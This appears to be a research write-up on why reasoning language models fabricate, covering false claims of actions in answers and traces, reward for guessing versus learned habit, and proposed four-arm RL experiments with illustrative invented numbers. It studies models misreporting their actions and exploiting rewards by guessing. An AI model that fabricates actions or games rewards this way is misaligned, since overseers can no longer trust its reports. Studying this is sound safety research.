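Before editing anything, researchers could sort responses into four categories. They would take cases where the log shows no action and record whether the trace claims one and whether the answer does. With invented counts for 100 responses, the result might look like this:

| | Answer claims the action | Answer doesn't claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace claims the action | 30 | 10 |
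| Trace doesn't claim it | 20 | 40 |

Carry-over from the trace could explain at most 30 of the 50 false claims in the answers. The other 20 had no matching claim in the trace, so they need another explanation, such as a habit or a reward for pleasing the grader. The 10 responses in the upper right show that a model can invent an action in its trace and leave it out of the answer.

The lower-left category should be split further into traces where the model never mentions whether it acted and traces where it admits that it didn't, as in Halstead and Westover's example. A false answer after an admission is the clearest evidence against carry-over, because the model had already written the truth. Finding these cases requires a full trace, but no editing or retraining.

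## Separating a learned habit from a reward for guessing

A false answer with no matching false statement in the reasoning trace may come from a learned habit or from a reward for guessing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which reasoning models were worse than ordinary models at declining unanswerable questions. Both explanations predict this result, so to separate them, researchers have to independently vary the penalty for false statements in the trace and the credit for abstaining.

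### How a trace penalty can teach abstention

Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing an obscure date correctly. An outcome-only reward gives it 0.1 on average for guessing and 0 for abstaining.

Now add the average sentence score of the trace to the reward, as FSPO does. A model that is working towards a guess may invent supporting details, so its trace might average −0.3. A trace that only says "I can't recall the date" makes no claim for the verifier to contradict, so it scores 0. The expected rewards become

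guess: 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2

abstention: 0 + 0 = 0

The penalty makes abstaining more rewarding relative to guessing, even though the grade for an abstention is unchanged. If the model then fabricates less, the penalty may have removed a learned habit, or the model may simply be guessing less because the reward for guessing is lower.

A model that learns to write "I can't recall the date" in its trace will probably write the same in its answer, even if the trace score affects only the trace's tokens, as in FaithRL.

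### Four arms from one checkpoint

A better design trains four copies, or "arms", of one checkpoint. In all of them a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer −1. An abstention earns −1 in two arms and 0 in the other two, and one arm of each pair also has a step-level penalty on false trace statements. (Without the penalty, GRPO treats the −1 grade for abstaining exactly like the usual reward of 1 or 0, because it rescales the rewards within each group.)

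Everything else stays the same, including the training questions, the number of sampled responses, the optimizer settings and the compute budget. Researchers train each arm several times with different random seeds, because two runs of the same arm also differ by chance.

With invented numbers, the rates of fabricated answers might be:

| | No credit for abstaining | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
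| No trace penalty | 40% | 22% |
| Trace penalty | 34% | 18% |

The penalty lowers fabrication by 6 percentage points without the credit and by 4 with it, an average of 5. The credit lowers fabrication by 18 points without the penalty and by 16 with it, an average of 17. Using both lowers it by 22 points, 2 fewer than the sum of their separate effects.

Those 2 points may be fabrications that either change would have prevented. But the penalty also has fewer fabrications left to prevent once the model gets credit for abstaining. It removes 15% of the fabrications without the credit (6 of 40) and 18% with it (4 of 22), so researchers should decide in advance whether to compare points or proportions.

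The 4-point drop is the best test of the habit hypothesis. Both models in that comparison already get credit for abstaining instead of making a poor guess, so the penalty must be doing something more to lower the rate. Suppose the four rates had instead been 40% with neither, 26% with the penalty only, 22% with the credit only, and 21% with both. The penalty would then remove 14 points without the credit but only 1 point with it. Someone who ran only the first two arms would see the 14-point drop and might attribute it to truthful traces, even though credit for abstaining lowers the rate at least as much.

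The sizes of the two effects depend on how large the researchers made the credit and the penalty, so the table doesn't show that guessing matters more than three times as much as false trace statements. The researchers should try more than one value of each.

Effects this small require several seeds. If repeated runs of the same arm vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average penalty effect has a standard error of 3 points with one run per arm and 1.3 points with five runs per arm, or 20 in total. Even with five, the standard error of the interaction would be 2.7 points, which is too large to measure an interaction of 2 points.

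### Removing the trace, then holding it fixed

Even the 4-point drop may not be due to a habit. The penalized model writes cleaner traces, so less carry-over could explain the whole drop. Researchers therefore need to test every arm in two more ways after training.

The first test turns thinking off, so no trace exists from which a false statement could carry over. The second turns thinking on and gives every arm the same prewritten traces, as in a crossover. These traces should come from the original checkpoint, so that no arm receives its own text, and should stop before stating an answer. Some should contain a confirmed false claim and others none.

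Continuing the invented example:

| Arm | Own trace | Thinking off | Same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 44% | 39% |
| Penalty only | 34% | 42% | 36% |
| Credit only | 22% | 25% | 22% |
| Both | 18% | 24% | 20% |

The penalty has an average effect of 5 points when the models use their own traces, 2.5 when they use the same trace, and 1.5 with thinking off. About half of the effect therefore remains when the traces are identical. That half must come from a lasting change in the parameters, and the rest from differences in the traces.

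The effect may be smaller with thinking off because all the training took place with thinking on, and a habit might not fully transfer. The model may also reason in the answer itself. A null result with thinking off would therefore be weak evidence against a habit. The shared trace is a closer test, but it misses any effect a habit has while the model is still writing its reasoning.

A lasting change may also reflect new knowledge, since the verifier's scores can teach the model facts. To check this, researchers could include questions about events too recent for the models in any arm to know about. They could also count false claims of having run code. The credit for abstaining on factual questions doesn't directly reward a model for admitting that it has no tools, so a difference between arms in these false claims would suggest that the penalty had changed something more general.

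It isn't clear whether anyone has trained such arms and then compared them with thinking turned off. None of the three groups that penalized or scored traces reports answers after a shared trace. The procedure is practical. Testing 20 trained models on 200 questions, with two fixed traces per question and ten answers per trace, would take 80,000 responses, which would be short because the trace is already written. Hao and colleagues collected 45,000 responses for their experiment with inserted intentions.

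### Changing the value of an abstention

Researchers have tested the credit for abstaining more thoroughly than the rest of the design. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. In one version of the training, an abstention earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, and in the other it earned 0. The table gives average percentages for four sets of factual questions, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

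| Model and setting | Abstention earns | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no documents | −1 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | 0 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama, no documents | −1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | −1 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| | 0 | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |
| Llama, with documents | −1 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | 0 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

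The credit reduced wrong answers by 29 to 58 points and correct answers by 6 to 10. The models abstained selectively. Without documents, Qwen got 71% of its attempts wrong under the first reward and 41% under the second, so it mostly dropped questions it would have got wrong.

These results are strong evidence that the reward for guessing causes many false answers. They also limit how much the habit can explain. Neither version penalized false trace statements, so any habit this teaches didn't prevent a very large fall in false answers. The habit could still have a smaller effect within each version.

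Wei and colleagues also trained the same models to imitate reference answers, without reasoning traces. Both models stopped abstaining. When they answered without documents, Qwen's rate of wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 78.7%, and Llama's rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. Training a model to always answer can therefore increase false answers even when the training data contains no false reasoning.

The size of the credit matters too. A model with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) on average by guessing. If an abstention earns r, guessing pays only when

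p > (1 + r) / 2

Wei and colleagues tried several values of r with Llama on CRAG, with documents:

| Abstention earns | Guessing pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Wrong answers fell with every increase in r. The first increase lowered wrong answers by nearly 13 points and correct answers by fewer than 3, while the last lowered wrong answers by under 4 points and correct answers by 6.

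GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average, which helps explain the effect. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, and both earn −1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If abstentions earn 0 instead (r = 0), training makes them more likely. Wei and colleagues also describe abstentions as penalized whenever the group contains a right answer, but with r = 0 this is true only if right answers outnumber wrong ones. In a group with one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention, the average reward is −0.25, so the abstention still has a positive advantage.

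Wei and colleagues ran an experiment close to the arm with both changes. They combined the answer reward with a reward for the quality of the reasoning in three ways, and wrong answers stayed between 19.1% and 19.4%, compared with 19.4% with the answer reward alone. But the reasoning score also changed little, from 56.6% with the answer reward alone to between 54.7% and 59.1% with both rewards, so the experiment can't show what effect much better reasoning would have.

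The added reward also differed from a penalty on false statements. One version multiplied the answer reward by 1 plus the reasoning's quality score. A wrong answer would earn −1.8 with a quality score of 0.8 but only −1.1 with a score of 0.1, so better reasoning increased the penalty. In an analysis of the untrained Llama, responses that abstained scored 0% for reasoning. If the same grading applied in training, a trace that honestly concluded "I don't know" would earn no bonus.

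This work therefore covers three of the four arms, at least roughly, but lacks the one with only a trace penalty. Ren and colleagues' KnowRL experiments also have rough versions of three arms but lack the one with neither change. Combining the two studies wouldn't give a valid four-arm comparison, because they used different models, questions and rewards. Other methods train models to report a numerical confidence with each answer, but as Wei and colleagues point out, these models still answer every question, so the methods don't test the value of abstaining.

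### Training on false traces

The habit hypothesis holds that false statements in rewarded traces teach a model to fabricate. If so, training a model on deliberately false traces should make it fabricate more.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment with such traces. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace listed the cells explored by A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step. For some models, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze and its correct path appeared with a trace from a different maze.

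In mazes without loops, models trained on the right traces found a correct path 79.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for models trained on shuffled traces and 10.0% for a model trained without traces. In a second kind of maze, which can contain loops, the scores were 56.2% with the right traces and 89.1% with shuffled ones. None of the correct paths from the models trained on shuffled traces came with a valid trace.

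The researchers then trained the models further with GRPO. On the second kind of maze, the model that had learned from the right traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% correct paths, while its trace validity fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The distilled R1 in Nie and colleagues' experiment also produced better answers but worse traces during reinforcement learning. On mazes without loops, validity stayed at about 97 to 98%.

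But these mazes are a poor test of fabrication. The model can read the whole maze in the prompt, so it never has to recall a fact. It also can't abstain, and the score measures only whether its path is correct. Shuffled traces contain no information about the maze at hand, so the model can ignore their content without losing anything useful. A normal reasoning trace, by contrast, mixes true and false statements about the actual question.

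In a further experiment with such a mixture and 50,000 training examples, shuffling a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the share approached 100%. Ordinary traces are probably more like the mixture than like fully shuffled traces. The models often reached their limit of 32,000 tokens without producing a valid path, so unfinished responses may account for some of the errors. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude only that traces need not have a meaning people can interpret.

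In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), from the same research group, ran a similar experiment on questions about a supplied text. They fine-tuned two models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on correct answers preceded by either correct or incorrect traces. The incorrect traces named the wrong type of question and cited the wrong facts. Training on them did not consistently lower accuracy. In one example, a model trained on incorrect traces was asked for a man's second employer during a certain period. Its trace cited his work at an air force college years earlier, but it correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia.

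In these experiments, every false trace came before a right answer. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026, not the group behind the 312-paper survey) also trained models on responses with wrong answers in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 right responses and 25,778 wrong ones. Models trained only on the wrong responses reached 97.7% of the maths accuracy of those trained on the right ones. When tested on the training problems themselves, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 21.5 points after training on the wrong responses and 23.3 after training on the right ones, so it had not just memorized the wrong answers.

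Yu, Liang and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned how to organize their reasoning. However, they sorted responses by whether the final answer was correct, so the reasoning in many "wrong" responses may have been mostly true. Wrong responses also tend to come from harder problems, which might be more useful for training, and this could hide some of the harm done by the errors.

All of these studies measured accuracy, so the effect on fabrication is still unknown. A simple extension would be to take the models that Bhambri and colleagues trained on correct and incorrect traces and ask them questions that the supplied text doesn't answer. If the models trained on incorrect traces invented answers more often, even when both groups were given the same trace, that would be good evidence for a learned habit.

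### What the survey of 58 sources was looking for

The survey by Yu and colleagues, an unpublished manuscript, considers a neighbouring question, which is whether any single intervention makes a model better at reasoning but less reliable on facts. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning capability and ΔF the change in factual reliability, with higher scores better for both. They call the result a "joint adverse effect" if

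ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

The margins δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that the researchers decided in advance to treat as meaningful. The comparison must also be matched, which in a training experiment means that both versions start from the same base model, differ only in the intervention, and answer the same test questions under the same grader. Finally, the confidence region for the two changes must lie entirely beyond both margins.

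For example, suppose that both margins are 2 points. An intervention raises maths accuracy by 6 points, with a confidence interval of 3 to 9, and lowers factual accuracy by 4 points, with an interval of 1 to 7. Both estimates exceed their margins, but the factual loss might be only 1 point, so the study wouldn't establish a joint adverse effect.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 34 sources from their own collection and 24 from further searches. None met the criterion, even without the requirements about margins and confidence regions. They present this as a finding about how researchers design and report their studies, not as evidence that reasoning never reduces factual reliability.

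One of the candidate studies compared 12 pairs of models. All four reasoning models that were trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning beat their counterparts on two sets of factual questions. All three that were trained only with reinforcement learning did worse than theirs on TriviaQA. This could point to a problem with the reward, but the training data and optimization also differed.

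The survey's question is different from whether false statements in the trace cause fabrication. An outcome-only reward that improved maths and encouraged guessing could meet the survey's criterion even if false trace statements played no part. A trace penalty that reduced fabrication and left maths unchanged would support the hypothesis about traces but would not meet the criterion, which requires a joint adverse effect. The verdict on the 58 sources is therefore not evidence for or against either carry-over or a habit.

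Yu and colleagues also list experiments they consider missing. To test whether rewards favour answering, they propose randomized reward arms that start from one checkpoint. The arms would share the same data, budget, optimization and evaluation, and each would be run with several seeds. Researchers would count hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions. This proposal has no trace penalty because the survey treats the reuse of false claims as a separate hypothesis with its own test. Adding a trace penalty gives the four-arm design.

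The comparison by Wei and colleagues resembles part of this test, but they report a score on maths problems only for the version with credit for abstaining. The comparison therefore can't show whether removing the credit improves reasoning while increasing wrong answers.

### Verifiers, compute and larger models

The hardest practical problem is checking open-ended facts in the traces, since a failed search doesn't show that a claim is false. Yu and colleagues recommend a separate "unknown" label for claims that the evidence can't settle, but the reward still has to score them. Penalizing these claims may teach the model to leave out true but obscure facts, while ignoring them may teach it to fabricate details that nobody can check.

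A poor verifier can make training look successful when the model has mostly learned to abstain. Wei and colleagues' model gave wrong answers to 3.6% of questions when a simple rule graded its answers in training, compared with 19.4% when a language model did. But the rule-trained model's other scores imply that it abstained about 96% of the time and gave almost no correct answers. The rule may have rejected correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, which would have made abstaining the safest choice. A trace verifier that flags too many true statements could have the same effect, so researchers should report correct answers in every arm and count fabrications with a verifier that wasn't used in training.

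Checking traces also takes far more work than checking answers. With 2,000 training questions, eight responses to each and 40 claims per trace, one pass through the data requires 640,000 checks. A small model can compare claims with a stored document at that scale, but a web search for each claim would be expensive.

The training itself is feasible for small models. At the rates reported for FaithRL and FSPO, 20 runs would take about 600 GPU hours for models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and 1,920 for models with 7 to 8 billion.

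Results from small models may not hold for large ones, which know more and so need to guess less often. Wei and colleagues trained models with credit for abstaining. On CRAG with documents, this training lowered wrong answers by 24 and 29 points in two 3-billion-parameter models, but by only 9 points in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. These figures compare trained with untrained models, so they include every effect of the training. If the effect of a trace penalty shrank in the same proportion, 5 points in a small model would become about 2 in a large one. With the run-to-run variation assumed earlier, researchers would need about nine training runs per arm, or 36 in total, to distinguish a 2-point effect from zero in a large model.
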